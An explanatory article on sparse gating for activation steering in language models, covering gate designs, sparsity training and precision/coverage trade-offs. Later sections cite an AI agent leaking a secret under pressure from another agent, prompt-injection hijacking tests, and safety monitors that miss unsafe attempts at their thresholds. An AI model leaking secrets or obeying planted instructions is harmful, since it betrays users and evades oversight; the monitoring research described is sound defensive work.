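# Sparse gating for selective intervention in neural networks

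## Adding a signal to a network's activations, and what a gate does

Activation steering methods change what a trained neural network does without retraining it. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate values, called activations, and a steering method adds a chosen signal to some of them. The weights (the parameters set by training) don't change, so switching the signal off restores the original model. Researchers have used activation steering on language models to reduce toxic text, get more truthful answers, strengthen or weaken refusals, change emotional tone and suppress particular subjects.

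The simplest version adds the same signal at every step. A sparse gate is a rule, or a small learned function, that lets the signal through at only a few places. It is meant to keep most of the wanted change with much less damage to the model's other abilities.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a small model used in early steering work, each token's vector has 1,600 numbers.

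Each layer makes two such additions. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write them in roughly this form for the state h_i of the i-th token:

h̃_i = h_i + Attn(h_1, …, h_i)

next h_i = h̃_i + MLP(h̃_i)

Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens, and token i can draw only on tokens 1 to i. The MLP, a small ordinary network inside the layer, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

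### Dense steering

Suppose the aim is to make replies less rude. One collects examples of the behaviour to steer towards (polite text) and of the behaviour to steer away from (rude text), runs the model on both, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = μ_polite − μ_rude

Dense steering then adds that vector to the state h_t at every token t, multiplied by a strength α:

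h_t ← h_t + αv

A case with three units is small enough to check by hand. Say the model produces these activations on two polite and two rude examples:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, first example | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Polite, second example | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Rude, first example | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rude, second example | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The polite average is (3, 1, 2.5) and the rude average is (0, 3, 2), so v = (3, −2, 0.5). With α = 0.5, dense steering adds (1.5, −1, 0.25) to every token. Token A starts at (0, 3, 1), which looks rude, and moves to (1.5, 2, 1.25), halfway to the polite average on the first two units. Token B starts at (3, 1, 2), already close to the polite average, and moves to (4.5, 0, 2.25). Its first unit is now higher than in any of the polite examples. Unit 3 hardly distinguishes the two groups, and the 0.5 in v is probably an accident of the sample, but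 steering still adds 0.25 to that unit for both tokens.

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that even where adding a fixed vector is warranted, its effect on the output depends on the activations it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the result.

### The gated equation

Two extra terms deal with tokens like B and units like the third:

h_t ← h_t + α · g_t · (m ⊙ v)

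Here g_t is a single number between 0 and 1 for each token, m is a list with one entry per unit, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, setting g to 1 at token A and 0 at token B, with m = (1, 1, 0), changes A to (1.5, 2, 1) and leaves B unchanged. If every entry of m is 1, only the token gate remains, and if g_t is also 1 at every token, the result is dense steering. The closest published version of this formula is in *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies a token gate by two masks over units.

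The equation separates when to act (g), on which units (m) and how strongly (α). Papers often change more than one of these at once, which makes their results difficult to compare. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) hold v and α fixed and give every gate the same share of tokens to steer, so any difference in behaviour must come from which tokens the gate selected.

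A hard gate outputs exactly 0 or 1, while a soft gate can output any value in between, so it controls both when to intervene and how strongly. For example, a soft gate with g = 0.6 and α = 0.5 adds the same signal as an open hard gate with α = 0.3. If a hard gate stays at 0 throughout a response, the computation is identical to the unsteered model's, whereas a soft gate usually adds a little signal even on harmless text. Designers use penalties or thresholds to push gates towards zero.

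A fixed mask is computed once from the example data and stays the same for every token. An input-dependent mask, written m_t, also depends on the current activation. Take a token C at (3, 3, 1), which is polite on unit 1 and rude on unit 2. The fixed mask (1, 1, 0) would push both units and raise the first to 4.5. An input-dependent mask could still leave out unit 3, but act on each of the other two only if that unit is currently closer to the rude average. For C, this mask would be (0, 1, 0) and would move the token to (3, 2, 1). Token gates can ignore the input too. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) opens its gate at random, with a fixed probability at each token.

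An input-dependent gate needs a signal to act on, and many designs get it from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network. The SAE's encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds h by adding up fixed directions, each weighted by its number. These directions are the SAE's features, and many match a concept that people can name. ("Sparse" here refers to how few features are active at once, not to how often a gate fires.) To build a steering vector, the coin-flip paper encodes examples with and without a behaviour, finds the features whose average activity differs most, and sums their decoder directions. *Right Token, Right Time* uses such a direction both as the vector to add and to measure how far each token is from the target. The measurement takes one dot product per token, and the SAE doesn't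 have to run during generation. The quality of the steering depends on whether the SAE has learned suitable features.

### Why a change at one token reaches later ones

A signal added at a few tokens can also affect later tokens through attention. Each token's state yields a key and a value, and the newest token's state yields a query. The match between the query and each key sets a weight, and the attention head (one of several parallel lookups in a layer) outputs the weighted average of the values. Models store the keys and values of past tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. If a gate fires at token 5 in a middle layer, token 5 has different keys and values in the layers above, and every later token that attends to it there reads the altered version. The signal can also affect later tokens through the text, because once it has changed a word, the model continues from the new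 word even if nothing else of the signal remains.

Zhu and Zhu prove that changing an existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output as appending an instruction token to the prompt. Appending a token adds one more weighted value to the average that the head computes. Changing an existing token gives the same result if its new weight equals the sum of the existing and appended tokens' weights, and its new value equals the weighted average of their values. This requires a direction that changes how the token's key matches the current query without changing the token's value. The proof covers one layer at a time and holds all other states fixed, so it does not establish that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model. More direct evidence comes from their experiments on four models and five tasks. Steering a short span that began at the last prompt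 token, sometimes that token alone, often kept much of the control that steering throughout the response gave, and preserved general abilities better.

Repeated steering can also overshoot because its effects carry forward. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a change spreads up through the layers and forward through the tokens, so that small changes at every step compound. Their method instead edits the stored keys and values at one prompt position, once, before generation begins. They used it to make small models reason step by step. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering at each step left it at 74.2%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the same edit lowered the model's accuracy slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%. These results are better evidence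 that a single edit can have an effect than that it reliably improves accuracy.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports that some token positions influence later computation much more than others, so two gates with the same intervention rate can have very different effects depending on which positions they select.

### What acting everywhere costs, and how to measure it

Token B's activations were already acceptable, so the push could not make the reply noticeably more polite, but it did move them away from the values that later layers received in training. Fereidouni and colleagues similarly argue that moving units that carry no information about the behaviour, or that are already in the desired range, only disturbs the model. These disturbances add up over a long response, and researchers measure the result in several ways.

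Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 16 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Steering papers use it in two ways. Fereidouni and colleagues measure the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) likewise uses text unrelated to the words it steers. A gate that stays closed on such text will pass this test even if steering damages responses when the gate opens. The coin-flip paper instead uses another model, GPT-2, to score the steered model's output. This catches garbled text, but a model stuck in a loop can score well because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Papers therefore often report repetition as well. Rep-n is the share of n-token sequences that recur in a response, and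 distinct-2 measures the variety of its two-token sequences.

The usual test of knowledge and reasoning is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Some papers report the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which can start to fall before any answer changes. For overall quality, papers use pairwise judging, in which a separate language model picks the better of the steered and unsteered responses to the same instruction, shown in random order. A win rate of 50% means no preference.

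These figures should be reported with the size of the behavioural change, since a gate that barely acts will look harmless on all of them. One way to compare methods fairly is to limit the acceptable damage first. Fereidouni and colleagues allow perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the MMLU probability to fall by at most 3%, then find which method changes behaviour most within those limits.

### The first methods

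Three papers from 2023 set the pattern for the field, and only one of them comes close to steering everything.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make the model LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully by shifting the outputs of some of its attention heads. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell true answers from false ones using that head's output. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, and many did no better than chance. They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output along its truthful direction at every generated token. In the gated equation, m is therefore sparse and fixed, and g is always 1. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 43.5%. Stronger shifts made the model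 answer "I have no comment" more often.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the selection mattered. With each variant at its own best strength, steering every head reached 35.4% and steering selected heads reached 42.3%. A third variant, which changed the same number of individual units but scattered them across heads, reached 39.2%. It also distorted the model's next-token probabilities about seven times as much as steering selected heads did, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Changing few units evidently does not guarantee a small disturbance. Because the method adds the same vector at every token, Li and colleagues could write it permanently into the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds anyway, which would be impossible with a gate that responds to the input.

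Activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) present in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, is sparse in tokens instead. It takes one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts their activations position by position, and adds the result to the first few tokens of the user's prompt. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. An anger vector at working strength was nearly ten times the size of the activations it was added to. Random vectors of the same size changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, so size alone did not determine the effect. Turner and colleagues also tried a crude unit mask, adding only the first n of the vector's 1,600 units. Wedding-related text generally increased with n, but on one prompt the first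 1,120 units produced more of it than the full vector.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; later cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) replaced the single pair with hundreds. The two prompts in each pair share a multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, and v is the average difference in activations at that letter. The method adds v at every token after the user's prompt, which makes it the usual reference point for dense steering. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. On the same test, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, the opposite of the intended effect.

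Panickssery and colleagues found no significant harm on MMLU, where the probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without an added vector and between 0.57 and 0.65 with one, depending on the vector. That conclusion is somewhat generous, because their version of the test offered only two options. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the worst case lost nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. Larger multipliers also made the text visibly worse, which limited how large a vector they could add. They suggested intervening at a smaller and better-targeted set of tokens, hoping for a better tradeoff between the size of the intervention and its effect.

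## How a gate is made sparse

A sparse gate should output exactly 0 in most places, and its designer should be able to choose how often it opens. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, makes this difficult. It adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss, so it needs an output that changes smoothly. A hard gate's output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to a parameter usually has no effect and the gradient is zero.

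Designers have four main ways to make a gate sparse: an L1 penalty on a smooth gate, a hard concrete gate, top-k selection and a calibrated threshold. They differ in whether the gate reaches exactly zero, whether gradient descent can train it, and whether the designer can set the firing rate directly.

### An L1 penalty on a sigmoid gate

The simplest trainable gate computes a score from the token's activation and passes it through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one strictly between 0 and 1:

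G = σ(x), where x = w · h_t + b

Training sets w and b. To keep the gate mostly closed, the designer adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the gate's absolute values, to the loss. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) train their token gate this way in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* and write that the penalty makes many of the gate's values zero.

That is true of an L1 penalty on ordinary weights. The pull towards zero has the same strength λ however small the weight becomes, and standard solvers set the weight to exactly zero once it is close enough. But training a sigmoid gate changes x, not G itself, and the slope of the penalty with respect to x is

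λ · G(1 − G)

The penalty's pull on x is 0.25λ when G is 0.5, about 0.01λ when G is 0.01, and about 0.001λ when G is 0.001. When G is small, the pull shrinks almost in proportion to it. If the penalty alone changes x in small steps, G takes over eight times as many steps to fall from 0.01 to 0.001 as from 0.5 to 0.01. No finite x gives G = 0, so the gate never closes completely unless the designer rounds small values down to zero.

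The same factor multiplies the gradient of the main training loss, so a nearly closed gate is also slow to reopen. Training lowers a gate wherever opening it slightly further would reduce the main loss by less than the penalty weight λ per unit of G. The number of gates that end up nearly closed depends on the data, and the designer finds it out only after training. For this reason, *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to compare language models, describes the L1 penalty as a proxy for the number of active units.

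### The hard concrete gate

Designers usually care about the L0 "norm", the number of non-zero gates. An L0 penalty is the same for a gate at 0.1 as for a gate at 1, so it doesn't shrink the useful gates that stay on. But the count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by making each gate random during training and penalizing the probability that it is non-zero. They wanted to remove unneeded parts of a network, but the same kind of gate works equally well for choosing where to intervene.

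For each gate, training draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

Here log α is a learned parameter, unrelated to the steering strength α. A higher log α makes the gate more likely to open. The temperature β controls how strongly s concentrates near 0 and 1. Since s lies strictly between 0 and 1, the second line stretches it to a slightly wider range, from γ (just below 0) to ζ (just above 1). The third line then clips values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

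Louizos and colleagues used β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. With log α = 0, four draws of u give:

| u | s | Stretched value s̄ | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The gate is non-zero whenever s̄ is above 0, which means s must exceed −γ/(ζ − γ), or 1/12 with these settings. Solving for u gives the probability in closed form:

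P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

For log α = 0, this is σ((2/3) × log 11) = σ(1.60), or about 0.83. The gate is therefore exactly 0 in about 17% of draws. By symmetry it is exactly 1 in another 17%, and it falls between 0 and 1 in the remaining 66%.

The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities, which is a smooth function of log α. The main loss also has a gradient, because u doesn't depend on any parameter and z changes smoothly with log α when the draw lands between the clips. A clipped draw passes no gradient from the main loss, but unclipped draws of the same gate do.

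After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the randomness and use

ẑ = min(1, max(0, σ(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ))

With their settings, the final gate is exactly 0 once log α falls to about −2.4. At that point the probability of a non-zero draw is still 0.31, and the slope of the penalty is 0.21λ, not far below its maximum of 0.25λ. The slope also shrinks toward zero as the probability does, but the gate closes well before this matters. A gate can still end up partly open, though. If training leaves log α at 0, the final gate is 0.5.

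The penalty weight λ is a poor control for the number of open gates. In a small digit classifier, Louizos and colleagues found that a single λ cut the inputs from 784 to 219 and the first hidden layer from 300 units to 214, but left all 100 units of the second. They needed a separate λ for each layer to cut the second hidden layer to 33 units. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) found that more than 80% of an image classifier's parameters stayed active as they raised λ across several orders of magnitude. The share then dropped abruptly below 40%.

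They replaced the fixed penalty with a constraint. The designer names a target density ε, the largest share of gates that may be open on average, and λ adjusts itself during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(density − ε))

If too many gates are open, λ rises and pushes them shut. Once the density is below the target, λ falls and the main loss has more influence on training. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset λ to 0 as soon as the constraint holds, because its accumulated value would otherwise close more gates than necessary. Their method reached the chosen density across a wide range of targets, with almost no extra computation per step.

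Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, repeated one of these experiments and needed seven full training runs with a fixed penalty to get within a percentage point of 50% density, but only one with a constraint. They also give a one-variable example of why there may be no penalty weight that works. Suppose the task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. Minimizing cos x + c · sin x instead gives π/2 for any c below 1 and 0 for any c above 1, so no choice of c gives π/6. They add that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data.

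*ConSA* (2026) uses the same combination, training hard concrete masks on a model's attention to meet a target sparsity. It constrains the expected sparsity because the sampled sparsity varies from one pass to the next. Once the target is met, it stops sampling and rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

### Top-k selection

Top-k selection scores every candidate, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to exactly zero, so the gate opens for exactly k candidates. If four tokens score 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and k is 2, the gate opens for the first and third.

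Training the scores is harder. Raising the fourth token's score from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing, because the token is still in third place. The usual remedy is to multiply each selected output by its score, so that the gates become 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes this for networks that send only some tokens through a layer, and notes that it lets gradients flow back to the scores. *CoTFormer* (2023), which sends some tokens through the same layers repeatedly, trains its scores only through such a weight. The gradient reflects how useful the selected tokens were, but carries no direct information about whether an unselected token would have been a better choice.

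Top-k selection is straightforward for units because a layer computes all of them together. AUSteer, a 2026 steering method, uses it to choose which units to change. Selecting tokens is harder because a model generates them one at a time. In the example, whether the third token is among the top two can't be determined until the fourth has a score, and by then the model has already used the third. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) tested two solutions. One adds a training loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens above 0.5 and all others below it, so that a token's own score is enough to decide. The other trains a small separate network to predict whether a token will be in the top k. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) describes the same problem and a similar predictor. With either solution, the number of tokens selected during generation is no longer exactly k, because it depends on how accurate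 the predictions are.

A fixed k per response also suits steering poorly, because the gate opens k times even in a response that needs no change. Taking the top k over a whole batch avoids this. Suppose one response has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and another has scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With k = 2 per response, the gate opens twice in each. If the top four scores overall are kept instead, the gate opens three times in the first response and once in the second.

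*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced this rule for choosing which SAE features are active and found that, on activations from Gemma 2 2B, it worked better than a fixed k for each input. When the SAE is in use, there may be no batch to compare against, so the method averages the smallest selected value from each of many training batches and keeps any feature above that average. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains with batch top-k and then switches to a fixed threshold.

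### A threshold calibrated on held-out text

A designer who already has a useful score can choose a threshold for it instead of training the gate. The score might be a probe's output or the dot product of the activation with a steering direction. For example, to make the gate fire at the 20% of tokens least aligned with the target behaviour, the designer can score 1,000 tokens of held-out text, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the 200th lowest.

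When a gate steers, each intervention changes the activations of later tokens, and so their scores. Eshraghi and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on unsteered text therefore makes a gate of this kind fire too rarely. They instead calibrate the threshold by bisection with steering switched on, using 100 held-out examples separate from those that supplied the steering direction and from the test prompts. In each round, they generate text with a trial threshold, measure how often the gate fires, and move the threshold halfway towards the end of the range that would correct the error.

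Across two models and three target behaviours, every gate tested had a firing rate on new prompts within 4 percentage points of its target. The alignment threshold, for example, fired on 9–11% of tokens when the target was 10% and on 48–51% when it was 50%. But the calibration and test prompts came from the same kinds of text, and a threshold fixes the rate only for text like the calibration set. A gate meant to catch rare harmful passages should fire much less on ordinary conversation than on a set chosen to contain them.

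| Device | Reaches exact zero? | Trainable by gradient descent? | Firing rate set directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on a sigmoid gate | No, unless small values are rounded down | Yes | No |
| Hard concrete gate | Yes | Yes | Not with a fixed penalty; on average with a constraint |
| Top-k selection | Yes | Only through the scores of selected candidates | Yes, but only approximately for tokens during generation |
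| Calibrated threshold | Yes | No; the score comes from elsewhere | Yes, on text like the calibration set |

### Learning which units to change

Hard concrete gates are most useful when nobody knows in advance where to intervene and there are too many combinations to try. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used them in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* to search an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one token at a time and carries a set of units forward. The LSTM had 1,300 units, so there were about 118 billion ways to choose four.

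They wanted to flip a specific prediction, such as making the model prefer a plural verb where it had preferred a singular one. Their intervention replaces the chosen units instead of adding to them:

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

Where the mask m is 0, the unit keeps its value, and where m is 1, it takes a learned value from b. Training lowers the probability of the word the model originally preferred relative to that of the target word. One constraint limits how many mask entries are non-zero. Another limits how many lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that rounding the mask after training changes little. A further term uses KL divergence to penalize changes to the model's other predictions.

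De Cao and colleagues tested this on verb number and on whether the model continues sentences about a profession with "he" or "she". They compared changing the units once, at the subject of the sentence, with changing them at every token:

| Task | Where the units change | Predictions flipped | Units used | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | At the subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 |
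| Verb number | At every token | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 |
| Pronoun | At the subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.009 |
| Pronoun | At every token | 100% | 3.3 | 0.075 |

Intervening on fewer than 0.5% of the units was enough to control the model's prediction of either verb number or pronouns. Intervening at every token used even fewer units and flipped more predictions, but it disturbed the model's other predictions more than twice as much for verb number and about eight times as much for pronouns.

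De Cao and colleagues also compared the hard concrete gate with REINFORCE, a method that trains binary gates by trying random masks and reinforcing those that work. On verb number, the hard concrete gate flipped 92.3% of predictions with 4.3 units after half an hour of training. With the same sparsity setting, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to reach 87.6% with 6.0 units. With a looser sparsity setting, REINFORCE flipped every prediction, but it needed 20 units and 5.2 hours.

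The masks were fairly stable. Over ten training runs on verb number, with the change made at the subject, four units appeared every time, a fifth in 60% of runs, and a sixth in 30%. The method also worked on five newly trained copies of the LSTM, flipping 88.7% of predictions on average. All of this evidence comes from sentences built from templates, though, each involving one grammatical or social distinction. After training, the mask is binary and the same for every sentence, and the researchers manually chose the token at which it acts.

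### Learning which attention heads to change

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea to attention heads in modern transformers. Their method, JoLA, adapts a model to a task using only 200 examples. Earlier methods choose the heads first and then learn how to change them, so the selection may not suit the change. JoLA learns both together. If z is now a head's output, c a learned scaling vector and a a learned offset, the new output is

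z′ = (1 + g_c · c) ⊙ z + g_a · a

Each head has two hard concrete gates, g_c for scaling and g_a for the offset. If both are 0, the head is unchanged. The training loss is the usual next-token loss plus λ times the expected number of non-zero gates. The gates start open, and selection happens mostly as training gradually closes those that contribute little.

Lai and colleagues tested JoLA on 26 tasks and compared it with LoRA, a widely used method that trains small additions to the weights. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

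| Tasks | Model | Unmodified | LoRA | JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning (accuracy) | Llama | 53.7% | 66.6% | 70.6% |
| Commonsense reasoning (accuracy) | Qwen | 78.7% | 78.3% | 82.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (accuracy) | Llama | 40.0% | 42.1% | 47.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (accuracy) | Qwen | 37.2% | 46.2% | 51.6% |

The gains were uneven. On MMLU-Pro, JoLA raised Llama's accuracy in physics from 24% to 46% but lowered it in biology from 75% to 70% and in philosophy from 43% to 39%. The comparison also somewhat favours JoLA, because Lai and colleagues averaged each competing method's results over five settings instead of reporting the best. Part of JoLA's lead may therefore reflect how sensitive the other methods are to tuning.

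Their ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, are more informative about the gates. On six of the tasks, JoLA did better with gates than without them, and better with two gates per head than with one shared gate. It also outperformed three other ways of selecting heads. One was a trainable form of top-k, whose choices Lai and colleagues describe as unstable because gradients from so few examples are noisy. These tests measure success on the task JoLA was training for, so they don't show whether editing fewer heads protects the model's other abilities.

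The gating that Lai and colleagues call dynamic changes only during training. After training, they discard gates whose expected value is close to zero and fix each of the others at its expected value, which can be a fraction. The same soft selection of heads then applies to every token of every input. By contrast, the token gate that Nguyen and colleagues train with an L1 penalty computes a new value from each token's activation.

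A hard concrete gate can also respond to the input if log α is a function of the current activation instead of a single learned number. With the settings above, the final gate would be exactly 0 at every token where log α is below about −2.4. The constraint would limit the average share of training tokens at which the gate opens, but the share in any one response could still vary.

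## Precision and coverage: the two ways a gate can err

A gate that responds to its input can raise a false alarm, by firing on a token that needs no intervention, or miss a token that needs one, by not firing. Precision is the share of firings that are on tokens needing intervention, so false alarms lower it. Coverage is the share of tokens needing intervention that the gate fires on, so misses lower it.

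Precision and coverage both depend on the intervention rate p, which is the share of all tokens at which the gate fires, and the base rate b, which is the share of all tokens that need intervention. Deciding which tokens need intervention is difficult, but the arithmetic is the same under any definition.

### How the firing rate limits both

Take N tokens, and let H be the number of hits, meaning firings at tokens that need intervention. The gate fires pN times, so precision is H/(pN). There are bN tokens that need intervention, so coverage is H/(bN). Multiplying the first by p and the second by b gives H/N in both cases:

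p × precision = b × coverage

Suppose b is 5%, so that 50 tokens in every 1,000 need intervention. If p is 20%, the gate fires 200 times and at most 50 of those firings can be hits, so precision can't exceed 25%. If p is 2%, the gate fires only 20 times, so coverage can't exceed 40%. Both can reach 100% only if p equals b, so fixing p in advance at any other value limits one of the two, however good the gate's signal is.

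Detectors usually come with a different pair of numbers, coverage and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of tokens *not* needing intervention at which the detector fires. These give the intervention rate:

p = b × coverage + (1 − b) × f

When 2% of tokens need intervention, a detector with 90% coverage and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of only about 27%. In 10,000 tokens, 200 need intervention, and the detector fires at 180 of them. It also fires at 490 of the other 9,800. That makes 670 firings, or 6.7% of all tokens, and nearly three in four are false alarms. Perfect coverage would raise precision only to 29%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 42%.

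Similar numbers occur in practice. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, trained a probe to predict when an AI agent under pressure from another agent was about to leak a secret. The probe scores whole model calls instead of tokens. In the test episodes where the other agent asked for the secret, 38 of 1,825 scored calls leaked it, a base rate of about 2%. With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls, the probe caught 82% of the leaks. Those figures imply a precision of about 26%, close to the 24% Raghav reports.

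### False alarms over a whole reply

At a false-alarm rate of f = 5% per token, the gate fires 20 times on average in a harmless reply of 400 tokens. If firings are independent, the chance that it never fires is (1 − f)^400, or about one in a billion.

| False-alarm rate per token | Expected firings in 400 tokens | Harmless replies with at least one firing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | Nearly all |
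| 1% | 4 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 0.0025% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

Leaving 99% of harmless replies untouched therefore requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.0025% per token, 2,000 times lower than the detector's. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) similarly calculates that a 1% false-alarm rate per text of about 120 tokens requires a rate of roughly 0.01% per token. Even at the much looser setting of one false alarm per 100 tokens, every detector Itkin tested caught fewer than a third of the points where a hallucination began.

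Real firings are correlated, though, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and so tend to have similar activations and scores. A reply about medieval torture might keep a violence detector near its threshold throughout, while a recipe never comes close. The content that gates are meant to detect also comes in runs, so a gate that tracks it will fire in runs too. In the annotated texts that Itkin used, 0.4% of faithful tokens were followed by a hallucinated one, compared with 90.7% of hallucinated tokens, which gives hallucinated runs of about 11 tokens.

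Clustering leaves the average number of firings the same but concentrates them in fewer replies. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that with n chances to fire, the share of harmless cases affected lies between f and nf, however the firings depend on one another. At f = 5%, the most extreme clustering would leave 95% of harmless replies untouched and steer the other 5% from beginning to end. At f = 0.0025%, the upper limit for 400 tokens is 1%, so the 99% target holds even without independence. How much clustering helps has to be measured. In Raghav's experiment, a 5% flag rate per call reached 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent.

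A gate that decides once per prompt can raise at most one false alarm per reply. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in CAST, where a check on the prompt can switch steering on for all later tokens. With a 1% false-alarm rate per prompt, 99% of harmless replies are untouched and the other 1% are steered at every token. For 400-token replies, that averages four steered tokens per harmless reply. A token gate with a 1% false-alarm rate has the same average, but it slightly disturbs nearly every reply. The prompt gate is the better choice if even a few wrongly steered tokens do noticeable damage. However, it has to detect the problem from the prompt alone, and when it is right it steers every token of the reply, including those that didn't need it.

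Rates this low are hard to verify, because a gate that fires in more than 1% of harmless replies could still, by luck, not fire at all in a small test. The chance of that falls below 5% only after 299 independent harmless replies. Gao gives the general formula, which requires 59 cases for a 5% limit on the firing rate, and notes that repeated observations of one case don't count as independent. Calibrated thresholds also don't always carry over to new cases. On tests that used planted instructions to try to hijack an AI agent, Gao's thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7–20.0%.

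One of those monitors had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt outscored a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. Yet at the threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a gate will work at the threshold it uses, because AUROC averages over all thresholds.

### What it means for a token to need intervention

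So far the tokens that "need" intervention have been taken as given. There are two quite different ways to pick them out. One is presence: the unwanted concept is there at that token. The other is leverage: a push at that token would change the outcome. Leverage at token t can be written as

P(bad outcome without a push) − P(bad outcome with a push at t)

If an unsteered reply is harmful 80% of the time, and a push at one token lowers this to 20%, the token's leverage is 0.6.

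The presence of harmful content is neither necessary nor sufficient for steering to have leverage. To build their refusal vector, Lee and colleagues attach openings such as "Sure! Let me" and "Sorry I can't" to the same instructions. Neither opening contains anything harmful, but if the user has asked for help with a crime, changing "Sure" to "Sorry" can change the rest of the reply. In a history lesson that quotes a slur to explain how people used it, the slur is present, but the reply is harmless with or without steering. Steering at the slur can only garble the quotation.

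| Token | Unwanted concept present? | Could a push prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure", at the start of a harmful reply | No | Yes, possibly all of it |
| A late step in harmful instructions | Yes | Only what is still to come |
| A slur quoted in a history lesson | Yes | No |
| An ingredient in a recipe | No | No |

A gate that detects presence with perfect precision and coverage would miss the first row and fire needlessly in the third. A gate that reads activations instead of words can do better on the first row, because attention carries information about the request into the activations at "Sure". Whether it does depends on its training examples.

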